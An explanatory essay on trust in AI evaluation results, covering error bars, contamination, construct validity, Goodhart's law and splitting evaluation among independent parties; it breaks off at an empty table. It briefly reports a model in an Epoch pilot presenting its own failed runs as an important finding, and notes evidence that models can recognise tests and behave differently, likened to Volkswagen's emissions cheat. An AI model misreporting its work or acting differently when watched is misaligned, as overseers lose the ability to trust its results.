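# The independence of AI evaluators from developers and the role of trust in evaluation results

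## What an AI evaluation is and why its result has to be trusted

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI system, together with the grading and reporting that turn the system's behaviour into a result. Companies publish evaluation results when they release new AI products, buyers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge whether a system is dangerous. Most of these readers cannot repeat the test, so they have to trust whoever produced the result, which is often the company selling the product. One proposed remedy is to have separate parties build, test and grade a system, and in particular to use independent evaluators, which are organisations that can choose their methods, reach their conclusions and publish them without undue influence from the company or anyone else who supplies their resources. How much this helps depends on what readers have to trust.

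AI evaluation has few settled conventions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* was still asking the public how to define words such as "testing" and "evaluation".

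### From a goal to a headline

Suppose a city's housing office is considering using an AI system to answer residents' questions about rent support. The system is built around an AI model, a program that acquires its behaviour through training. In training, an automatic process adjusts a very large number of internal values until the program does well on a large set of examples, called the training data. A language model takes in text and produces text, and its training data includes much of the public web. The organisation that builds the system is the developer. Developers revise their models often, and each revision is a new model version, sometimes released under the old name.

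Someone first has to define the goal. "Is it good at rent support?" is too vague to test. "Does it correctly answer the kinds of questions that residents send in?" is better. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to write down an exact definition of what they want to measure, including what they leave out, before they run anything. (The network brings together nine countries and the European Union.)

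The test author then writes the tasks, here 500 questions, and decides what counts as success on each. Success may mean giving a single correct answer or satisfying a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Many evaluators use a published benchmark, which a stranger may have written for a quite different purpose.

Next the tester runs the system on the tasks and records what it does. An outside tester usually has no copy of the model and reaches it through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which a program sends text to a company's computers and receives the model's answer. The tester also has to choose the wording of the instructions around each question (the prompt), how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, and how many attempts it gets. Even small choices can change the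 result. Anthropic, a developer testing its own models, reported in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that relabelling the options in a popular multiple-choice benchmark from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5%.

A person or a program then grades each answer. A few lines of code can grade multiple-choice answers. Free text requires judgement, and because human judgement is slow and expensive, evaluators increasingly use a second AI model as an automated grader. Somebody then combines the 500 grades into one number and has to choose how. If the model gets five attempts at every question, the share of questions it solves at least once can be far higher than its average over the five. Finally, somebody writes the report, and the housing office reads that the system is "80% accurate".

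An evaluator is any organisation that writes the test, runs it or grades the answers. A developer can do all three.

### What the margin of error covers

A score of 80% on 500 tasks means 400 successes. With a different 500 questions of the same kind the number would have come out a little higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way of putting a size on that wobble. Treat the questions as a random draw from a very large pool of similar ones. If *p* is the share of successes and *n* the number of questions, then the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the score on the whole pool, is

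√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, roughly 3.5 points either way, so from 76.5% to 83.5%. To halve the margin, the test author would have to write four times as many questions.

Suppose a rival product scores 83%, a three-point lead. If each developer drew its own 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Giving both systems the same questions reduces this error because they tend to get the same ones wrong. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points, but a three-point lead is still within the 95% margin of error.

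The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often are not. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for questions that share a passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. If the housing office's 500 questions consisted of ten questions about each of 50 family situations, and the system tended to get all ten right or all ten wrong, the test would contain closer to 50 independent observations than 500. If the system always did so, the standard error would be 5.7 points.

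NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, performance on the wider set of similar questions. The simple formula fits generalised accuracy but overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. The housing office needs the generalised figure because it cares about next year's residents. For that, the 500 questions must resemble what those residents will ask, which no calculation from the scores can establish.

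These problems all come from sampling error, which statisticians know how to handle, though evaluators often leave it out. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, criticizes the literature for largely reporting scores without error bars. Other faults make the score wrong without changing its margin of error.

Test questions or their answers may have leaked into the training data, a fault known as contamination. The model can then repeat what it has memorised. Suppose 100 of the 500 questions had leaked and the model got all of those right, but got only 300 of the other 400 right, which is 75%. The reported score would still be 80%, plus or minus 3.5 points.

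The housing office also cannot tell whether this was the only run. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model's score on the same test can vary by more than the published gap between two competing models, as *evalci* points out. If the system had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the best of five runs would score about 82% on average. A tester can also try prompts until one works well. That is legitimate when the aim is to find out what a model can do, provided that the tester tunes the prompt on one set of questions and reports the score on another. The International Network lists ignoring this rule among the most common and consequential mistakes in such work. The choice of prompt can also change which model ranks higher. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values of language models, cites earlier work by Mizrahi and colleagues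 in which, on 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of differently worded prompts tended to reverse the ranking of the models. *GYROval*'s documentation states that its own intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

The grading may be unfair or mistaken. A lenient grader raises the score, and a wrong answer key can raise or lower it. Anthropic found that some questions in the same popular benchmark were mislabelled or had no answer.

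Finally, the tested version may differ from the version on sale. The developer may have revised the model since the test. A company that runs the model for customers may have compressed it to save money or configured it badly, and the International Network warns that different providers can serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities". The Network therefore tells evaluators to record the version and the provider, but a reader who sees only "80%" can't tell whether they did.

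### Measurement as a replacement for trust

People usually ask for numbers so that they can rely less on trust, so it may seem odd that an evaluation score needs so much of it. *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, David Manheim's 2016 essay on the blog Ribbonfarm, argues that measurement replaces intuition, which is often fallible, and trust, which people often misplace. The essay adds that measurement lets people deal with systems too complex for them to understand, though it leaves out most of the complexity. The score is supposed to meet all three needs for the housing office. The manager has an intuition from an afternoon of chatting with the system, the salesperson has given assurances, and nobody, including the developer, can tell from the model's internal values what it will tell a resident with two jobs and a lodger.

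But it can do so only if the office believes the data. Manheim gives the example of a job applicant whose statistics show an impressive sales record. Those statistics are worth something only if the applicant is presenting them honestly. Manheim adds in the Ribbonfarm essay that statistics offer some protection against other people's lies, but only to a reader who trusts whoever supplied the figures and understands how they were produced. It is hard for outsiders to check whether data was collected well. If someone who produced the numbers or has access to them has a motive to fudge them, the dishonesty is hard to detect.

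A developer is in this position. It knows what went into the training data and how many runs there were, and it has a product to sell. It can also mislead without inventing anything. All five runs in the example above happened, and a developer who reports only the best one has published a true figure and left out four others. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) proposes questions to ask of any metric before relying on it, including who can change the data and whether both sides could observe manipulation. In the housing office's case, the developer could change the data and the office could not observe it doing so. Manheim's earlier essay suggests splitting the tasks among people with no stake in the outcome, but warns that this is expensive and complicated.

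The historian Theodore Porter had examined the same connection by studying the people who produce the numbers. His book *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, attributes quantification by officials and social scientists to politics rather than to a wish to be like physicists. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) summarises the book's thesis that insistence on impersonal rules is a response to distrust, both inside a discipline and in the society around it. A close-knit group of specialists with a secure position can work by tacit judgement, but a group with powerful critics retreats to numbers and fixed procedures because these leave it less discretion and so less to answer for.

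Porter gives the example of American accountants, whose leaders argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone are never informative enough. They saw accountancy as an art of interpretation and thought the public would do better to rely on professional judgement. They largely failed, because regulators feared that investors would lose confidence and wanted standard categories. The profession had to set up its own standards board to stop a government agency from dictating everything.

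Calculating costs and benefits did not settle disputes over the projects of the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, sent representatives to congressional hearings to challenge the calculations. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build the same large dam, but their different methods of counting benefits gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the public dispute lasted more than a decade. The eventual response was to impose uniform methods and bring in outside experts, mostly academic economists, to apply them.

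These are American public bodies under political attack, and a software company has more obvious reasons to publish numbers, starting with advertising. Porter concedes a similar point about accountants, that where there is money there will be numbers. Distrust explains the demand that the numbers follow a standard procedure. The Kings River dispute shows what can happen when each interested party does its own calculations. Porter writes of accounting that "the rules are never self-enforcing", and it normally takes other experts, who must themselves be trusted, to determine who has broken them.

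### Trust and verification

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as a three-part relation in which one person trusts another *to do* a certain thing. The person who trusts accepts being vulnerable and relies on the other to be both competent and willing. In *Epistemology of testimony and values in science*, Margitay (2020) names competence, conscientiousness and honesty as what makes a scientist's report worth believing. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives a nearly identical list: competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters", as quoted in *O'Neill 1: Trust*, a case study for the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF).

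In an evaluation, honesty means reporting what happened, including disappointing runs. Competence means knowing how to write a fair question and how to get a model to show what it can do. Care means doing the dull checks that nobody would notice were missing. An evaluator can have one of these qualities and lack another, as an example from Anthropic shows. Its staff tested some models for social bias with a benchmark called BBQ, on a scale where 1 means strong stereotyping and 0 means none. Some models scored 0, and the team was pleased. Then a colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether they had checked that the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they were not. The team was honest and qualified (one of the company's best engineers had spent an uninterrupted week on the implementation), but it had skipped a simple control.

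Anthropic's account of an outside test suggests that an evaluator can mislead through lack of competence, or at least of inside knowledge. Researchers at Stanford ran a suite of evaluations called HELM on models from several developers, using one prompt format for all of them to keep the comparison fair. Anthropic's models were designed for a different format, and the company complained that HELM gave a misleading picture of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the researchers had a decent reason for their choice, but the complaint is plausible. It matters for any proposal to hand evaluation to outsiders, because removing the developer from the test addresses a motive for dishonesty but doesn't make the tester more careful, and it may exclude the people who know the system best.

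Verifying a claim differs from trusting it because you check the claim yourself, so the character of the person who made it matters less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beyond a certain point, the more one person monitors another, the less the first can be said to trust the second. Parts of an evaluation are easy to verify. Anyone can divide 400 by 500, and anyone with the answer key and a complete log of the model's answers can regrade a multiple-choice test. The International Network asks evaluators to keep such logs, with the settings and the software version, but anyone using a log still has to trust whoever produced it. Repeating the whole run through an API costs more, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. An outsider can't search the training data for leaked questions unless the developer provides access to it.

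Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that even scientists who work together do not need to trust one another. They need only *rely* on one another, which means acting on the assumption that the other person can do the job and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on a hitter while knowing that the best hitters miss more often than not, and a lost hiker follows a stranger's uncertain directions but asks again at the next opportunity. It seems the housing office ought to treat an evaluation the same way, acting on it for now while looking for a second one. But Machery holds that reliance is justified only where there are genuine signs of competence and the right intention, and the intention is in doubt when a company evaluates its own product. Machery also cites a senior scientist who, delighted with a junior colleague's first results, stopped reviewing the original data, not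 knowing that the colleague had made them up.

Computer-checked proofs show how far verification can go. A person or an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic. The checker is close to an ideal grader because its result doesn't depend on who benefits or how confident the proof sounds, and anyone can run it again. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof or how many earlier attempts failed. The failed attempts do matter if the claim is about how often the system can prove such theorems. A reader depends on the checker having no faults, so designers keep its core small enough for others to inspect.

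The reader must still know that the formal statement matches the claim in the headline. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the file mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the conjecture would be trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The checker would rightly accept a one-line proof, since it verifies only the statement in the file. A less contrived example comes from Lean, a widely used proof language, where subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0. A statement that overlooks this may not mean what its writer intended. Somebody competent therefore has to read the definitions. This is much less work than checking the proof, and several people can do it separately, but running the checker again can't replace it.

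### Easy to verify or useful

Residents' questions about rent do not come with formal statements, and when useful things are hard to verify, people are tempted to measure what is easy to verify instead. The Ribbonfarm essay calls this strategy "obvious, mediocre, and common". Manheim returned to the subject in 2023 with examples from other fields. Counting the lines of code a programmer writes is easier than judging how well the code works. The h-index, which universities use to compare scientists by their citations, was shaped largely by what data was available, and its inventor recommended it partly because it was easy to look up. Nutrition researchers can easily collect data by asking people what they eat, but the answers are inaccurate and easy to falsify.

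The housing office could buy a test of 500 multiple-choice questions about the regulations and publish the answers afterwards, so that anyone could easily recompute the score. But residents send muddled messages that leave out the fact their case depends on, and the office most needs to know whether the system will ask for it. Testing that takes realistic conversations, a rubric and a grader with some judgement. The questions must also stay secret so that they do not end up in anyone's training data. Each of these requirements makes the result more useful but harder for an outsider to check.

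The International Network sees the same tendency in automated grading, where the decision to automate can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score instead of what they set out to measure. The Network recommends making that decision a deliberate step in the design and comparing the automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample. This is sound advice, but someone has to choose the sample, judge it and report how often the human and automated grades agreed.

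Manheim accepts that choosing a metric because it is easy can be reasonable when little is at stake, as long as the choice is intentional. That choice is harder to defend for a system that will tell people whether they can expect help with next month's rent. A housing office that wants the more useful test will need testers and graders it can trust.

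## What a score leaves out of a complex goal

Suppose the housing office finds testers and graders it can trust completely, and they make no mistakes. They test two systems, A and B, and score each out of 100 for usefulness, honesty and safety. System A gets 90 for usefulness, 60 for honesty and 60 for safety, and system B gets 70, 75 and 70. The manager asks which one is better.

### Many qualities in one number

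The usual way to combine the three marks is to average them. If they count equally, B wins with 71.7 to A's 70. If usefulness counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, A wins with 75 to B's 71.25. More generally, if usefulness has weight *w* and honesty and safety share the rest equally, A's total is 60 + 30*w* and B's is 72.5 − 2.5*w*. The two are equal when *w* = 12.5/32.5, or about 0.38, so raising the weight on usefulness from a third to two-fifths changes the winner.

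Whoever sets the weights therefore decides the ranking. The marks can't show which weights are right, because the weights describe what the office wants. Averaging also lets a strength make up for a weakness. An office that required a score of at least 65 for honesty would reject A no matter how useful it was.

The Ribbonfarm essay lists this reduction of many dimensions to one among three ways a metric fails to capture a complex system. The other two are that metrics leave out what causes what, and that people come to treat the number as the goal. Its example is economics, where everybody values every good differently and economists compress all those preferences into one figure for "social utility", whose meaning is hard to specify.

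Published rankings of AI models have the same problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into an overall index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable led 167 to 164. A software company that looked only at the overall figure would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

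Leaving a subject out of a benchmark gives it a weight of zero in the overall result. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity. They deliberately omit government and real estate to follow the most advanced models in the fields where those models will matter most. This choice is reasonable for their purpose, and they explain it openly, but it makes the overall result nearly useless to a municipal housing office.

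An obvious remedy is to publish the marks separately. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends using several measures that constrain one another, each covering one dimension. For a system that screens job applicants, these might be how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects from different groups at equal rates, and whether its performance holds up for applicants from other backgrounds. Separate marks would show the housing manager that A is more useful and less honest. The manager would still have to buy one of the two products, but could see the trade-off and defend the choice.

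### From a measure to a target

A number can predict something well without having any influence on it. The Ribbonfarm essay illustrates this with two consecutive statistics courses at Carnegie Mellon University. Grades in the first course help predict grades in the second, because what students learn in the first affects how they do in both. If the department marked the first course more generously, the grades would go up, but the students would be no better prepared for the second.

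The housing office could make the same mistake. Suppose the products now on the market that cite regulations are also right more often, because careful training on housing law leads to both. The office could then easily estimate accuracy by counting citations. But if its contracts required a certain number of citations per answer, developers could meet the requirement by adding citations to wrong answers.

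People make this kind of mistake more easily once they have *reified* a number, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a real thing. For example, they easily go from "scores on IQ tests have risen" to "people have become more intelligent". According to the essay, this is fairly harmless until someone bases a decision on the number. Schools care about test scores because the scores measure learning. But once the scores determine who graduates, teachers have an incentive to show pupils how to substitute each multiple-choice option into an equation until one fits, which works even for pupils who can't solve it.

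Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people are rewarded for improving it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim distinguishes Goodhart's point from a similar one that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have made earlier. Campbell looked at how people exploit the metrics used to judge them, while Goodhart noticed that what economists had inferred about a system could stop holding when the rules changed, even if nobody cheated. A measure can still carry some information after it becomes a target, as exam results do about pupils who have crammed for them, so the common paraphrase "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" is too strong as a general rule.

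In the 2023 paper, Manheim traces such failures to unsuitable data, imperfect correlation, misused correlation, and unclear or conflicting goals. The first is the familiar problem of collecting what is easy to collect.

Imperfect correlation causes trouble even when nobody responds to the metric. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but among the very tallest people the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. For the housing office, suppose that test scores and the quality of real advice have a correlation of 0.7 across the whole market. The office shortlists the top scorers, whose scores vary only half as much as those of the whole market. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, the correlation within the shortlist is

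0.7 × 0.5/√(1 − 0.7² + 0.7² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.44.

The test has become a weaker guide among the very products the office is choosing between.

Misusing a correlation means rewarding something that merely accompanies the goal. In Manheim's example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, so she tells the class that part of their grade will depend on how many questions they ask. The students then ask more questions, including ones that waste the class's time.

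A goal can also be unclear or contradictory from the start. One member of the city council may want fewer phone calls to the office, another may want every eligible family to claim rent support, and a third may want to spend less on it. If they avoid the argument by agreeing to count "enquiries resolved", a system could score well by telling people they don't qualify. Manheim thinks structured discussion and compromise can sometimes resolve such disagreements, and that an incoherent metric is often worse than none.

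### Whether a test measures what its name promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its authors say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Validity depends on what the test is claimed to measure as well as on its questions. A multiple-choice test on the rent regulations could be a valid measure of whether a system knows the rules without being a valid measure of whether it gives residents good advice.

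*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The search started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. The reviewers recorded how each paper defined the quality it was testing, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

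About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took all their questions from readily available datasets. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended quality.

A test borrowed from another setting can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its numbers keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle awkward numbers.

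A benchmark can be good even if its paper fails to defend it, so these figures don't measure how many of the 445 benchmarks are invalid. The reviewing also took a good deal of judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks for technical reasons, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank the models in roughly the same order (psychologists call this convergent validity) and agree less with a reasoning benchmark (discriminant validity).

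Many of the safety benchmarks failed the first check. Among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content, the correlation between two rankings was often close to zero or negative. Ability benchmarks had the opposite problem, as those labelled "reasoning" and those labelled "knowledge" ranked the models so similarly that the labels hardly distinguished them. Desai and colleagues also separated benchmarks that use an automated grader from all the others, and found that sharing that feature predicted similar rankings, while sharing a subject did not.

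Desai and colleagues' most useful example is BBQ, the bias benchmark on which some Anthropic models had once looked perfectly unbiased because they weren't answering the questions. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it stereotypes men or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy figure is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. A company could publish it in good faith, and readers could still mistake an improvement in reasoning for an improvement in fairness.

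Low agreement does not always mean that a test is bad. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that safety may have many parts, so two good tests of different parts could rank the models differently. General ability may also raise a model's results on every capability benchmark and hide real differences between reasoning and knowledge. Their method is most useful for flagging benchmarks whose questions someone should check. It can also support a benchmark by showing that it measures something distinct, as it did for tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for turning down harmless requests. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on those tests.

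Epoch AI also reviews individual benchmarks. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that the group had verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed, and lacked enough information to reach a verdict on four others.

### Test results and useful work

One way to check how much benchmark scores mean is to test models on real work. In October 2026, Epoch tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, in five areas that included graphic design, data centre research and experiment design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, as well as its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

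*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues reject the interpretation that the models were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. The work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had handed it in, and the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A rubric with one line for running the experiment and another for presenting the results could give credit for work whose main conclusion was wrong.

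Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In October, Hong and colleagues had offered one explanation for such gaps, that benchmarks often compare new models with older ones rather than with people. A model can therefore lead such an index without being good enough for the job.

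This is a small test at one unusual employer, and the staff were in effect judging whether models could do their own jobs. The choice of tasks also affects the average. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on its first attempt, so the remaining tasks make the models look less capable than the full set would have.

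A single average can also hide how reliable a model is. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, ran 18 models from several developers and compared three results: accuracy on a single try, how often a model solved a family at least once in repeated attempts, and, most strictly, how often it succeeded consistently across both repeated attempts and variants.

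The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and solved every family of questions at least once. They solved an average of 85.8% of the families consistently, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

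Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. A system that has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, will get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The same arithmetic applies to a resident who needs four right answers to complete a claim. The exact percentages don't apply to the housing office, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and easier questions would produce fewer errors. But a system described as "97% accurate" can still fail about one in nine residents who need four right answers.

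### Noticing when a test has stopped working

A valid test can lose its validity over time. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that AI tests belong to the same competitive environment as the products they assess, and so lose their value as developers adapt to them. The usual response is to replace an outdated benchmark with a harder one. The essay acknowledges that this is necessary but argues that it always leaves overseers a step behind developers. It recommends that overseers regularly check whether their tests still work.

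The essay suggests several signs that a benchmark may no longer be valid. Scores may rise rapidly to the maximum, or the best systems may score about the same. Test questions may turn up in training data, as OpenAI found with several benchmarks when it reported on GPT-4. Benchmark results may also improve while results in actual use do not. The essay proposes that every major evaluation framework have a sunset clause, so that a benchmark lapses unless someone shows that it is still valid. It also proposes that evaluators with different incentives work alongside one another.

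Most tests leave a model's parameters unchanged, and the model adapts to them only later, when the developer trains the next version with the results in mind. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology therefore goes too far when it describes AI models as adapting to an evaluation while it is under way. But the essay also points to evidence that advanced models can recognise when they are being tested, and a model could behave differently for that reason without further training. The essay compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over, though an AI model could do something similar without anyone having intended it.

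Overseers can notice that a test has drifted from reality only if they have another way to observe reality. Epoch did this by giving the models the kind of work its staff do. A public authority would have to follow what happens to people after they use a system, but a March 2026 NIST report cited in the essay found that such monitoring was much less developed than testing before release. Without that information, the authority would learn from a sunset clause only when to worry about a test.

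### What a rough measurement is worth

Imperfect tests can still be useful. Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, holds that a measurement, however fuzzy, counts "if it tells you more than you knew before". The Ribbonfarm essay quotes this with approval and adds that Hubbard's method tends to be most valuable where nobody has measured anything before. The housing office is in that position. Even a test whose correlation with good advice is only 0.44 gives the manager more information than a salesperson's assurances.

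Manheim replies that a good enough measurement can cost more than it adds to an experienced person's intuition. Hubbard's method for telling when this is so is to estimate the value of the information, but that is itself fairly complicated. Manheim offers no simple rule, but warns against relying on intuition alone to decide when intuition is enough. For the housing office, a test is worth buying only if some possible result would change what the office does.

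Hubbard's condition also requires that the reader know more afterwards. Someone who reads BBQ accuracy as a measure of reasoning has learned something, but someone who reads it as proof of fairness may be more confident and worse informed than before. Reporting a margin of error wouldn't help, because the figure is a good estimate of something other than fairness. So Hubbard's argument is a good defence of rough tests but not of mislabelled ones. It is also weaker for tests that developers are rewarded for scoring well on, since the scores may become less informative each year.

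Independence can therefore help correct a dishonest result, but it can't make an invalid test valid. If a developer publishes only the best of five runs, an independent evaluator with enough access can report all five. But if the office needs a system that asks residents for the missing fact, and the test consists of multiple-choice questions on the regulations, the same evaluator will honestly report a score of 80% that has little to do with the office's problem. An outsider with no stake in the product may be more willing to admit that the test is unsuitable, but replacing it still takes someone who knows what residents ask and what a good answer would be.

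## Why splitting the work among several parties should reduce the need for trust

Schools have long had to deal with test-givers who have a stake in the results, and a common solution is to divide the work. The Ribbonfarm essay borrows its remedy from testing companies, where somebody watches the test takers for cheating, the graders are anonymous, and the people who write the test have no stake in the outcome. Manheim calls this "disaggregating responsibility" and thinks it may be the best way to reduce the risk of dishonesty.

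An examination board can keep graders anonymous so that candidates can't bribe or plead with them. It can also hide candidates' names from the graders, who then can't favour a friend or unknowingly be kinder to one candidate than another. Manheim mentions only the graders' anonymity.

In a similar arrangement for the housing office, the developer might build the system, a tenants' charity write the 500 questions, a university department run them, and retired benefits advisers grade the answers without knowing which product gave them. The manager would no longer have to believe that the developer was honest about everything, only that none of the others distorted the result or that somebody would have noticed if they had.

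This reasoning rests on four assumptions:

1. The people under test have a motive to distort the result.
2. To distort it, they must control some step in producing it.
3. The people who take over those steps don't share the motive.
4. Talking them into it is harder than distorting the result alone.

The developer clearly wants a good score, and it always keeps some control because it builds the system. It can train the system to do well on the expected kind of question, much as teachers can coach pupils for a multiple-choice exam, and no arrangement of testers and graders will prevent that. The other parties may also have their own motives. A charity may want its test to become the standard, a university department may hope for another contract, and a rival company would welcome a low score.

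### Chains and checks

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the arrangement. Suppose a developer that does everything itself has a 10% chance of distorting the result. Now give the writing, running and grading to three separate parties and suppose, pessimistically, that each of them is just as likely to distort it. If a false result requires all three to take part, and they decide independently, the chance is

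0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If any one of them can spoil the result alone, it is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1%.

The same three parties can therefore make the result a hundred times safer than the developer working alone, or nearly three times riskier.

The difference lies in who can see and correct whose work. When a job is only divided into steps, one bad step can spoil the result. A test author who quietly picks easy questions does this however carefully everyone else behaves. To get anywhere near the 0.1%, the parties have to check one another. For example, two people could grade the same answers separately, or someone could get the tester's complete log and rerun part of the test.

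Removing the motive to distort the result helps even if nobody checks anything. If each of the three parties had only a 1% chance of distorting it, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. But suppose the developer kept one of the three jobs, and that job alone gave it as much opportunity to distort the result as all three had. Its own chance would still be 10%, so the overall chance would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.99², or 11.8%, which is slightly worse than when it did everything.

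The calculation for collusion also assumes that the parties make up their minds independently, and a shared paymaster undoes this. Suppose one company pays all three. In 5% of cases it leans on them and they all give in. In the other 95% they act independently, and each distorts the result just often enough to bring its overall rate to the same 10% as before. All three now take part about 5% of the time instead of 0.1%. Somebody who investigated each party separately would notice nothing, since each is still honest nine times out of ten. (An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the paymaster changes.)

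Extra people make a result more trustworthy only if they have no motive to distort it or can catch someone who distorts it.

### Teachers grading their own schools' papers

New York State changed who graded its high-school Regents Examinations but left the exams much the same. Pupils must pass several of them to graduate. Until 2012, teachers at each pupil's school graded the papers, though not necessarily the pupil's own teacher. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined about 1.6 million of these papers from New York City between 2004 and 2010.

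The system already had checks, but teachers at the same school carried them all out. Two teachers rated every essay, and a third stepped in if their scores differed by more than one point. If a mathematics or science paper scored between 60 and 64 out of 100, just below the pass mark of 65, different teachers had to rescore its open questions.

If the graders had been impartial, the number of pupils at each score would have changed gradually from one score to the next, but there were too few papers just below the pass marks of 55 and 65 and too many at or just above them. Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores further from the pass marks and used it to estimate how many papers should have fallen just short. They concluded that teachers had raised the scores of about 44% of the papers near the pass marks, or nearly 6% of all papers. Tests for younger pupils in the city, which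 the state graded centrally, showed no such jump at their pass marks.

In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal published an analysis of the suspicious scores. That spring the state banned schools from re-scoring papers that had narrowly failed, and in 2012 about half the city's high schools tried sending their papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools graded them. The table gives the estimated share of papers near the pass mark of 65 that teachers pushed over it.

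| June exams | Grading rule | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
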